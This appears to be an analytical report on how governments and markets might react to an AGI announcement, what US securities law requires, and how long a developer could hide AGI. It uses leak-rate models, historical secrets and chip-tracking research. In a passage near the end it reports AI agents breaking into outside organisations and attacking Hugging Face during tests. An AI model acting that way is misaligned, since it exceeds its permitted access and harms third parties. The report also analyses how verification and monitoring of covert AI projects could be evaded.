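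The participants first struggled to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Each participant's estimate of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI, so the lack of an agreed definition shaped the advice the imaginary president received.

Participants responded to the same news in opposite ways. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many participants also favoured more investment, looser energy regulation, or giving the laboratories sensitive and even classified data. If Chinese officials split in a similar way, the effect of an announcement would depend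 heavily on which group had more influence over Xi at the time.

The exercises are better evidence of how a government would handle AGI at home than of how a rival would respond. The participants all advised the American side, and the company approached its own government without making a public declaration. Participants also heard about the Chinese programme first, which probably made them readier to see the company's news as part of a contest, and they made their choices without any real risk of losing a city. Rich Girven, writing about the exercises for RAND, calls this field of policy "still largely speculative".

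Events in 2026 provide only weak evidence of how rivals would respond to an AGI announcement. Three weeks after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that, for him, AGI had arrived, Xi was in Washington and the American and Chinese governments were announcing talks on AI. This doesn't show that China responded calmly to the remark, because the governments had agreed in May to hold the talks, and Brockman's claim was weak enough for Chinese officials to ignore easily. CNAS published its assessment of Beijing's priorities a week before the model Astra came out, so it cannot show whether Astra changed them. Public behaviour is also a poor guide to the responses that matter most, because a government that had reacted by sending more spies to San Francisco would be unlikely to disclose it.

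## How markets might respond

Investors could respond to an announcement of AGI within minutes, long before a government had decided whether to believe it. Their response would affect the share prices of companies whose work AGI could do, the share prices of companies that build AI or supply its chips, interest rates, and the supply of credit.

If AGI really would ruin a company's business, its shares ought to be worth less, and a quick fall in their price only means that investors have noticed. Economists call this repricing, and it is not dangerous in itself. A fall can become destabilising if investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell whatever the price, lenders stop lending to sound companies, or the public loses confidence in its banks.

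### Software, chips and AI companies

Companies that sell office work, or software for doing it, are the most obvious losers. In early February 2026 their shares fell sharply on much smaller news than AGI. Anthropic had released a tool for legal work, such as reviewing contracts, with a four-paragraph announcement. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) reports that the software shares in one large fund lost almost $1 trillion over the seven days to 5 February. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports a six-day loss of $830 billion for a different group of software companies. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% in one day.

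Few investors thought the legal tool itself was worth that much. An analyst at KeyBanc explained the worry: "While today it's legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance." Investors in February had to infer that the threat could spread beyond legal work. A company announcing AGI would be telling them that it extended to every kind of office work at once, so a believable announcement would probably affect more industries.

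Some of the February losses had other causes. Alphabet said it would spend more on AI than investors expected, and the chip designer Arm issued a disappointing revenue forecast. Ford and Reinicke point out that the software makers ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed their earnings targets or reported losing customers to AI. The episode is good evidence that investors fear replacement, but it is little help in estimating how much business these companies would lose.

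Good news about AI can also hurt companies that supply the industry. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, because investors feared that a cheap Chinese model would reduce demand for its chips. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reports that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% that day. Vistra, a power company whose shares had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centres, fell 28.3%. Microsoft, which mostly buys chips rather than selling them, fell only 2.1%.

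DeepSeek had launched its free assistant several days before share prices fell sharply. By that Monday the assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, which may have drawn investors' attention. Nvidia was also expensive, at 56 times its earnings, and AI shares had just jumped on President Trump's announcement of a $500 billion data-centre plan. Shares in a company with a lower valuation might have fallen much less on the same news.

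An AGI announcement could move Nvidia's shares either way, depending on what it implied about the cost of building AGI. If the developer had needed a vast data centre, rivals would order more chips. If a modest one had been enough, investors might sell, as they did in January 2025.

The effect on rival AI companies is just as uncertain. If OpenAI announced AGI, Anthropic's shareholders might decide that they had invested in the wrong company, or that Anthropic would reach AGI too in a few months and was now worth more. They have little trading history to go on. Anthropic sold shares at $83 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, where the shares opened at $111.50 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). They closed at just over $97 on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That was about 13%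 below the opening price.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors would trade shares in companies connected to it. They did this in June 2026, when a report that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing drove down the shares of its backer SoftBank and of several banks, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

Days chosen because markets moved sharply are poor evidence of how markets usually respond. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked instead at every major model release by four leading laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025, 30 dates in all. They found no clear movement in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around these dates. Most releases, it seems, either contained little that investors had not expected or helped some companies while hurting others.

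Two later events more closely resemble an AGI announcement, but neither shows clearly how markets would respond to one. Word of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos leaked in March 2026. Anthropic didn't choose the date, so strategic timing can't explain any price moves in the following days. But Iran was striking data centres in the Gulf that month, and the war could also have moved prices. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president's remark about AGI came with a new product, test scores and a warning about the model's hacking ability. Any of these could have moved share prices that week.

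The price private investors will pay for OpenAI is more telling. In September the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors who believed that OpenAI had AGI and would keep the profits from it would hardly have objected to $1.4 trillion. Those who held back may have doubted either point, though AI shares in general had also weakened that autumn.

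### Why surprise matters

A share price already reflects the events investors think might happen and how likely they think those events are. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth $100 a share if AGI never comes and $70 if it does. If investors put the chance of AGI at *p*, the share should trade at about $100 − $30*p*. When AGI is confirmed, the price falls from there to $70.

| Chance investors already gave AGI | Price before the news | Fall when AGI is confirmed |
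|---|---|---|
| 10% | $97 | 28% |
| 30% | $91 | 23% |
| 60% | $82 | 15% |
| 90% | $73 | 4% |

The same announcement would cause almost twice as large a percentage fall in the share price if investors had given AGI a 10% chance as if they had given it 60%. A vague claim would cause a smaller fall than the table suggests. If it raised investors' estimate from 10% to only 50%, the share would fall by about 12%, to $85.

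Gradual disclosure can give investors time to reduce their debts, though it doesn't reduce the total loss. If a developer's regular reports raised investors' estimate from 10% to 30%, then to 60%, and finally to certainty, the share would fall by 6%, 10% and 15%, and would still end at $70. Suppose a fund has bought $100 million of these shares at $97, using $75 million of borrowed money. If the price drops straight to $70, the shares are worth $72 million and the fund can't repay its loan. If the news had come in three steps over a year, the fund could have sold some shares after each step to buyers who were in no hurry, and used the money to pay down its debt.

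Concealment does the reverse, since it keeps investors at 10% until the news comes out. A developer that stayed silent to avoid upsetting markets would make the eventual fall as large as possible, and a leak could trigger it at a bad time.

However, reports that raise expectations can be wrong and cause investors to lose money. If investors had marked the share down to $82 and AGI then turned out not to be real, the price would jump back by 22%, and anyone who had sold before then would have taken an unnecessary loss. Software shareholders who sold in February 2026 may turn out to be in this position.

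### When a fall becomes a crisis

Selling can lead to more selling even without much debt. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said the February sell-off "self-perpetuates" because falling prices lead other people to sell. Debt makes this worse, because a lender that demands its money back forces investors to sell when they would rather hold.

The February episode came closest to real trouble in the loan market. Ford and Reinicke report that more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies fell to distressed prices in four weeks, meaning that traders saw a serious risk of not being repaid in full. Private equity firms have bought many software companies, commonly with loans that the software companies must repay from future subscriptions. If lenders lost confidence in those subscriptions, a company could fail because it couldn't renew its loans, even though its customers were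 still paying and AGI had not yet replaced any of its products.

AI developers commit to buying computing power years ahead and depend on investors to keep paying for it. If one laboratory's announcement persuaded investors that its competitors had lost, those competitors might be unable to pay for data centres they had already ordered, and the builders and their lenders would lose money. The announcement could therefore damage the industry that supplies the laboratory's own chips and power, even if the laboratory only wanted to report a success.

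A more speculative worry is that an announcement could weaken confidence in banks. If a developer said its system could break into almost any computer network, depositors might move their money before anyone had attacked a bank. Warning banks and their regulators before the announcement would make sense.

Neither sell-off became a crisis of this sort. The day after the DeepSeek fall, Nvidia's shares were up nearly 6% in Frankfurt, according to Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025). That recovered about a quarter of the loss. Both episodes were also narrow. In January 2025, investors could sell shares in chip makers and buy government bonds, whose yields fell. After an AGI announcement, investors might not agree on which assets were safe.

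US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. A pause gives people time to read the announcement, but it doesn't help them check whether it is true, nor does it help a company with a loan due within days.

Central bankers have mostly discussed other effects of AI. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices of AI companies looked stretched and could fall if people became less optimistic about the technology. An AGI announcement would be close to the opposite shock, with AI working better than expected and everything else losing value. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI affects the natural rate of interest, which is roughly the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down.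 That debate would matter after an announcement, because a central bank might want to cut rates to calm investors while expecting AGI to require higher rates soon.

### Do investors expect AGI?

If investors already expect AGI, the table above implies that markets would react mildly to an announcement. Share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect, since AGI could raise some companies' profits, put others out of business, or kill the shareholders. Some economists have looked at interest rates instead.

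Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the best-known argument in an online post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or drives humanity extinct. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises.

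The textbook version of this is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *m*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points, and an extra point of extinction risk raises it by one.

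Chow and colleagues checked the growth half of the argument against yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They got similar results using forecasters' long-term inflation expectations in 89 countries. In the original post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong, though the argument doesn't show which.

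It has drawn several objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that the effect depends on the kind of growth people expect. Expecting more of today's goods might make people want to borrow, but someone who expected AI to produce a treatment for ageing in ten years would want to save up for it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. Households differ in the paper's model, so faster overall growth need not make all of them want to borrow.

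Andrews and Farboodi tested how US government bond yields respond to AI news. They measured the change in yields from 30 trading days before each of their 30 release dates to 30 days after, and again over a shorter window of 15 days each way. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce moves as large.

Long-term yields fell for about six weeks, with an average decline of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%, which is a large move for such a big market. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would give a result this strong about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead of drawing new dates, gave weaker results of 8% and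 15%.

Andrews and Farboodi separated the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed around them. The median predicted date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress. The direction of the result stayed the same when they dropped any three dates, though the result was sometimes no longer statistically significant.

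Investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predicted. Taken literally, the simple model implies that an average release cut expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi call these effects large and discuss other explanations. Gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of what they earn and so buy more bonds, or AI may make government debt safer.

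The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* works through the second idea. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only slightly more, so it is better able to repay its debts. The post calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Its estimate of the fall in yields is less certain, at about 0.7 percentage points in the main text and 1.01 in the notes. Either figure is many times larger than any change Andrews and Farboodi observed, so on this account investors are pricing in a very small AI boom. The effect would disappear if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, or if AGI moved income from taxed wages to lightly taxed profits.

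According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fall around releases of models whose weights stay private and rise when developers publish the weights. If that holds up, bond investors care who will control AGI as well as whether it exists, and the same breakthrough could push interest rates down or up depending on whether the developer published the weights.

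For a developer deciding whether to announce AGI, the size of the market's reaction matters more than its direction. Nothing in the bond market suggests that investors have priced in growth of 30% a year. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had still not shown up in interest rates. Perhaps investors think AGI will change less than its builders expect. If investors are wrong, a convincing announcement would cause falls close to the largest in the table.

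In Andrews and Farboodi's charts, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. Outside testers often had the models by then, so some of the news may have reached investors early. The same could happen to anyone planning to surprise the market.

### What a listed company must disclose

Because Anthropic is a listed company, keeping AGI secret is a question of securities law. US law requires a listed company to file quarterly and annual reports, and to report certain events, such as a bankruptcy, within four business days, but it does not require the company to publish every important fact as soon as it learns it. Building AGI is not one of the events that must be reported. The theft of AGI might be, because those events include serious cybersecurity incidents, although the attorney general can allow a company to delay reporting such an incident if disclosure would threaten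 national security or public safety.

Anything the company does say must not mislead. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, but that half-truths can be. If Anthropic warned shareholders that a competitor "may" one day build AGI when it had already built its own, that would look like a half-truth. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks. The court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so AGI could be important to shareholders well before anyone was sure of it. Under the same decision, a company may answer a question with "no comment", but it may not lie.

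A company therefore can't use disagreement over what AGI is to claim that a system is immaterial. The test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the system important, whatever its builders call it.

Nasdaq's rules are stricter than the statute and require listed companies to disclose important information promptly except in unusual circumstances. A company may wait if it can keep the matter confidential and early disclosure would harm a legitimate business aim. If rumours or unusual trading suggest that the news has leaked, the company may lose the right to stay silent and have to make a clear public statement. The European Union has a similar rule for companies listed there.

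Private notification is easier to reconcile with the law. The US rule against selective disclosure applies to what companies tell shareholders and market professionals, so a company may brief the White House without telling its investors, but officials may not trade on what they learn.

Staff who know about a hidden AGI can't trade the company's shares, and the company can't safely sell new shares or buy back existing ones, which is awkward if it pays staff partly in shares and often needs to raise money. A sudden ban on employee trading might itself make outsiders suspicious.

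OpenAI is still private. Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), and the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Until then it doesn't have to file quarterly reports, but the ban on fraud also covers private share sales. If OpenAI hid that it had achieved AGI, the most likely victims would be sellers, such as an employee who sold shares cheaply the month before the announcement. Buyers would have a complaint if the company had hidden a danger.

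These duties may not restrain a company that believes it has AGI. Courts impose damages years later, and a company expecting to dominate the world economy might think it could afford even a very large fine. A government project with no shareholders would not have these duties.

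## How long AGI could be kept secret

A developer that hides AGI has to keep it secret from both foreign intelligence services and the public, and the intelligence services will probably find out first. A spy or a hacker can tell a rival government everything without the press finding out, and the rival has good reasons not to publish what it has learned. A developer that fears a preventive attack should therefore care mostly about how long it can keep the secret from rival intelligence services, while one that fears a market crash should care mostly about how long it can keep it from the public.

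A developer that keeps AGI secret will know when the press reports it, but may never find out that a foreign government has known about it for a year.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge secret that held. The US Army set up its Manhattan District in August 1942, and the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The public did not learn what it was for until three years later, on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

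The Soviet Union learned of British research on an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project began. In September 1941 an agent in London, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on a British committee's conclusion that a uranium bomb was feasible. The following spring a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the silence meant they were working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs was already spying for Moscow when he joined the American project in late 1943, and by June 1945 he had handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

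Soviet leaders were slow to act on this. They ordered work on uranium to resume only in September 1942, a year after the report from London, and the laboratory under Igor Kurchatov started the next year. They were fighting for survival and suspected that the reports might be a British trick. A rival can learn about AGI some time before acting on it, which gives the developer a little more time than the espionage alone would suggest.

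Congress knew less about the Manhattan Project than Stalin did. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders got $800 million approved while only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. In a memo, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described how the War Department had refused a committee's request to see the plant at Pasco, Washington. A year earlier, he had talked a congressman named Engel out of an immediate visit to check stories of waste. When the department needed more money, Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that it was for a project "of the most secret character".

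People still talked about the Manhattan Project. Its official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, about 40 a month, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In March 1944 John Raper, a Cleveland newspaperman, published a story about the secret town at Los Alamos and the physicist who ran it. The historian Alex Wellerstein discussed this and several other wartime leaks in an interview carried by WQXR. According to Statecraft, Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, caught one of the few informed congressmen talking to a reporter, then took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it.

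During the Second World War, the American press followed a voluntary censorship code, and in 1943 the censors asked editors not to mention atomic energy. An AI company could not count on similar help from the press. A reporter who heard about hidden AGI in peacetime would probably publish the story within days.

### Counting the people who know

A simple model shows how the number of insiders affects the life of a secret. Suppose *N* people know it and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any month, independently of the others. As long as *N* × *p* is small, the *exposure rate*, meaning the chance per month that a secret still kept comes out, is about

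*λ* = *N* × *p*.

The chance that the secret survives *t* months is then e^(−*λt*), and the median time until it leaks is 0.69 ÷ *λ* months. The table uses an invented *p* of 0.01% a month. The middle column is for six months because Aschenbrenner wanted roughly that much extra time for safety research.

| People who know | Chance the secret lasts six months | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 17% | 2 months |
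| 1,000 | 55% | 7 months |
| 100 | 94% | 69 months |
| 30 | 98% | 231 months |

The model uses a constant monthly chance of exposure, so a secret that has lasted a year is as likely to come out in the next month as it was in the first. The real chance probably varies, because a frightening test result or a round of dismissals could push several people to talk to a reporter in the same week. Insiders also differ a great deal in how likely they are to talk. If ten of the 1,000 each had a 1% monthly chance of talking, those ten alone would double the exposure rate.

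The Manhattan Project shows that *N* should count only the people who could explain the secret, and *p* should count only disclosures that reach somebody who takes them seriously. With 130,000 insiders, the model predicts 13 exposures a month and a median life of under two days for the secret. Investigators opened about three times as many cases as predicted, yet the secret lasted three years. Most workers did not know what they were making, so they could give away only fragments, and few of the 1,500 cases revealed anything the public could understand.

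Discovery by a rival and discovery by the public need separate rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month a rival's spies have a 10% chance of discovering the AGI and the public has a 2% chance of hearing about it some other way. The median time until the public finds out is then about 35 months. The rival learns when its spies succeed or when the news is published, whichever comes first, so its median is about six months. The rival finds out before the public in five cases out of six. Under these assumptions, secrecy mostly gives the developer a long period in which its main competitor knows about the AGI but its own citizens don't.

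### Grimes's leak rate

The best-known attempt to measure *p* is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), by a physicist who wanted to discredit conspiracy theories. Grimes used a model close to the one above, but with a yearly rate instead of a monthly one. He took three secrets that had come out, assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated the lowest rate consistent with that assumption.

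| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic testimony at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes used the lowest leak rate, the assumption most favourable to the conspirators. Even so, he found that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would almost certainly have come out within four years. To keep the risk of exposure below 5%, a group could have at most about 2,500 members for a secret lasting five years, and 125 for one lasting a century.

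The FBI and PRISM leak rates are so far apart that they give almost no guidance on how long an AGI project could stay secret. With 1,000 insiders, the FBI rate implies that the secret would have a median life of nearly three years, while the PRISM rate implies about 170 years. The invented rate of 0.01% a month is about five times the FBI rate and almost 300 times the PRISM rate.

The PRISM rate is so low because Grimes counted the agency's whole staff as insiders. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that this count includes everyone from the director to the janitor, when the real number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people had known, Grimes's own method would give a rate a hundred times higher. Grimes admits that the true number was probably much lower and says he inflated it on purpose. That was reasonable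 because he was arguing that secrets are hard to keep, and the inflated count made them look easier to keep. A developer that used his rate to plan its own secrecy would seriously underestimate the risk of a leak.

Another bias has the opposite effect, making secrets seem more likely to leak than they are. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and nobody can count the ones that haven't. Hagen also objects to the Tuskegee dates. Grimes counted from 1947, when he judged that the study had become unethical because penicillin was available, but the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. By Grimes's own headcount, thousands of people shared the secret, which lasted 40 years. Using 40 years in his formula lowers the Tuskegee rate by a little over a third. The correction is fair, but small compared with the doubt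 about headcounts.

Hagen's more damaging objection is to Grimes's assumption that any leak ends the secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the National Security Agency's access to customer data in 2006, and two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised concerns before Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Researchers published papers on the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was still going on. The public may therefore not accept a story until years after somebody first reveals it. Hagen still agrees that, other things being equal, a bigger group is more likely to be exposed.

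Grimes's model also contains a mathematical mistake. When the number of conspirators falls over time, its curves show a falling probability that the conspiracy has already been exposed, even though, as Robbins says, an exposed conspiracy can't be made secret again. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) added that statisticians had been publishing models with changing risks since 1972. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a form that adds up the risk over time. Robbins concedes that the error hardly affects the original conclusions.

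For a short secret, it matters more that Grimes treats the yearly exposure rate as the probability that at least one person leaks, so the rate can never exceed 1 however many people know. Under his formula, even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This is why his largest conspiracies all fail after a little over three years. His model therefore can't describe a secret that a big company would be lucky to keep for a few weeks.

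A case from the technology industry is closer to what a developer would face. Google began work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, in spring 2017. The Intercept exposed it in August 2018 and reported that only a few hundred employees knew about it. If 300 people knew for 16 months, Grimes's method gives a rate of about 0.014% per person per month, close to the invented figure of 0.01%. This is a single exposed project, subject to the bias Hagen describes, but it suggests that the invented figure is not absurd for software engineers who have strong opinions and know journalists.

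### When machines do the research

If *N* matters this much, automated research could make secrets last far longer. Kokotajlo makes this point in his essay for the AI Futures Project, contrasting a future AGI project with Dragonfly and with Maven, Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Both needed many engineers, some of whom objected. AGI could write the code and run the experiments itself, so only a few teams, the security staff and the company's leaders would know. In the table, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100 raises the chance that a secret lasts six months from 55% to 94%.

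The gain would be smaller in practice. An engineer replaced by a machine still knows that the project exists, so *N* includes everyone who was ever told and stays high for years. Dismissing these engineers might also raise *p*. Grimes similarly expects panic and disunity among the remaining members of a conspiracy that gets rid of people quickly.

Hackers, customers and foreign agencies could also expose the secret. Suppose that together they have a 2% chance of doing so each month. The median time before exposure then falls only from seven months to six with 1,000 insiders, but from 69 months to 23 with 100. Below about 200 insiders, the outside risk is larger than the risk from insiders, and each further halving of the staff reduces the total risk by less.

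AI agents might also expose the secret. They leave logs, they can act on systems outside the company, and a developer might have trained them to report wrongdoing. Kokotajlo notes that the best way to train AGI might involve learning continuously from millions of customers. That would be hard to hide, but he expected secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrived within a few years.

### How long developers have waited so far

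In the same essay, Kokotajlo guessed that the disclosure gap was typically three to nine months. He gave no data. He published the essay in April 2025 after keeping it in draft for about a year, so the guess may describe an earlier period.

The cases since then are hard to date because there is no obvious day on which a product first worked. Claude Mythos leaked in March 2026, before Anthropic had announced it, so the model stayed secret for less time than the company had planned. OpenAI was publicly discussing GPT-6 Astra's possible cyber capabilities by 7 August, almost four weeks before the launch on 3 September. It must have had a working version before 7 August, but it is unclear how long before.

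A better estimate comes from the training curve that Anthropic published on 4 December, which includes three unreleased models dated August, September and November. If each model first worked in the month given, the curve was published three to four months after the August model worked, two to three months after the September model and at most about five weeks after the November model. OpenAI's figures came out about nine months after the acceleration they revealed had begun, though some of the models were already on sale.

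These few cases fit Kokotajlo's guess reasonably well, with some gaps shorter than three months. They can't rule out longer gaps, because a capability that a developer has hidden for two years would not be on the list. Hagen makes the same point about conspiracies. Both companies also published their figures voluntarily, when they wanted to persuade others to slow down.

Security incidents give another rough measure of how long AI companies can keep bad news secret. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The oldest break-in had gone unreported for three to four months. OpenAI had much less time, because its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July,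 and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, and published a full report on 26 August.

An attack is harder to keep secret than a model that quietly does a year of research in a month, because an attack has a victim, who can go public without asking the attacker and may be legally obliged to report it. A developer can also be slow to notice an incident, so part of Anthropic's delay may have been ignorance rather than secrecy, whereas a developer would almost certainly notice AGI. Still, the comparison suggests that a hidden system's agents could expose the project if they can reach the internet, even if no employee leaks it.

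### What outsiders can see

Modern AI needs large buildings full of specialised chips, and these are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure how hard. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Satellites can reliably spot such sites when nobody is trying to hide them. In the test behind this finding, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

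Sites of that size are also few enough to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though it probably misses some in China. There could be tens of thousands of candidates at a tenth of that size, and they could look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

Chips can also be traced. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that better research would shrink the last figure to about a million, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But Epoch has located sites holding only 15% of all the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

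Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on one analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. If a state were actively hiding a site, they would not rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips where they are made. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites, so inspectors would learn less from finding any one site.

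Researchers' activities could also reveal a secret AGI project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. An intelligence agency could track a group that small through hiring, travel and publications. If twenty well-known specialists stopped publishing in the same spring, somebody abroad might infer that they were working in secret, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 when he noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

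A rival could not learn from any of this what a known data centre has produced. The leading companies' sites are known, and a rival can photograph the roof, estimate the power supply and work out roughly how many chips are inside, but still not know whether the model trained there last month is a modest improvement or AGI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre and accounting for everything the known ones do. The second requires access to the chips or to the people who use them.

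The second problem applies to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, and outsiders are much further from solving it. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could monitor chips without revealing trade secrets, but these need much more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what chips are doing if the operator wanted to mislead inspectors. They add that inspectors would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run, which is difficult even when the operator cooperates.

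A crucial discovery may need very little computing power. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Ideas that work on that scale often fail on a larger one, so a developer would still need a big cluster to turn the idea into AGI. But a big AI company already has one, and its data centre need not change when the experiment works.

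Physical evidence is therefore useful mainly for detecting a government that is trying to build AGI at a secret site. When a company is famous, rivals can already see from its buildings that AGI could be developed there, but they need an insider or a stolen file to learn whether it has been. Insiders are also the easiest way to check. Scher puts whistleblowers first on his list of ways to find a covert project, and Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, although their effectiveness depends on how many insiders there are and how loyal they are.

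### Who may speak

The law can raise *p* by protecting insiders who speak. Current rules mostly protect those who go to officials, so the disclosures they encourage are more likely to reach the developer's own government than the public or a foreign rival.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also protects some AI employees. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has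 used it.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who built the system but had no such duties would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers any employee but mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Keeping AGI secret is not in itself illegal, so an employee worried only that the public didn't know would have to show a danger or a breach of the law to be protected. Neither law gives special protection for telling a newspaper.

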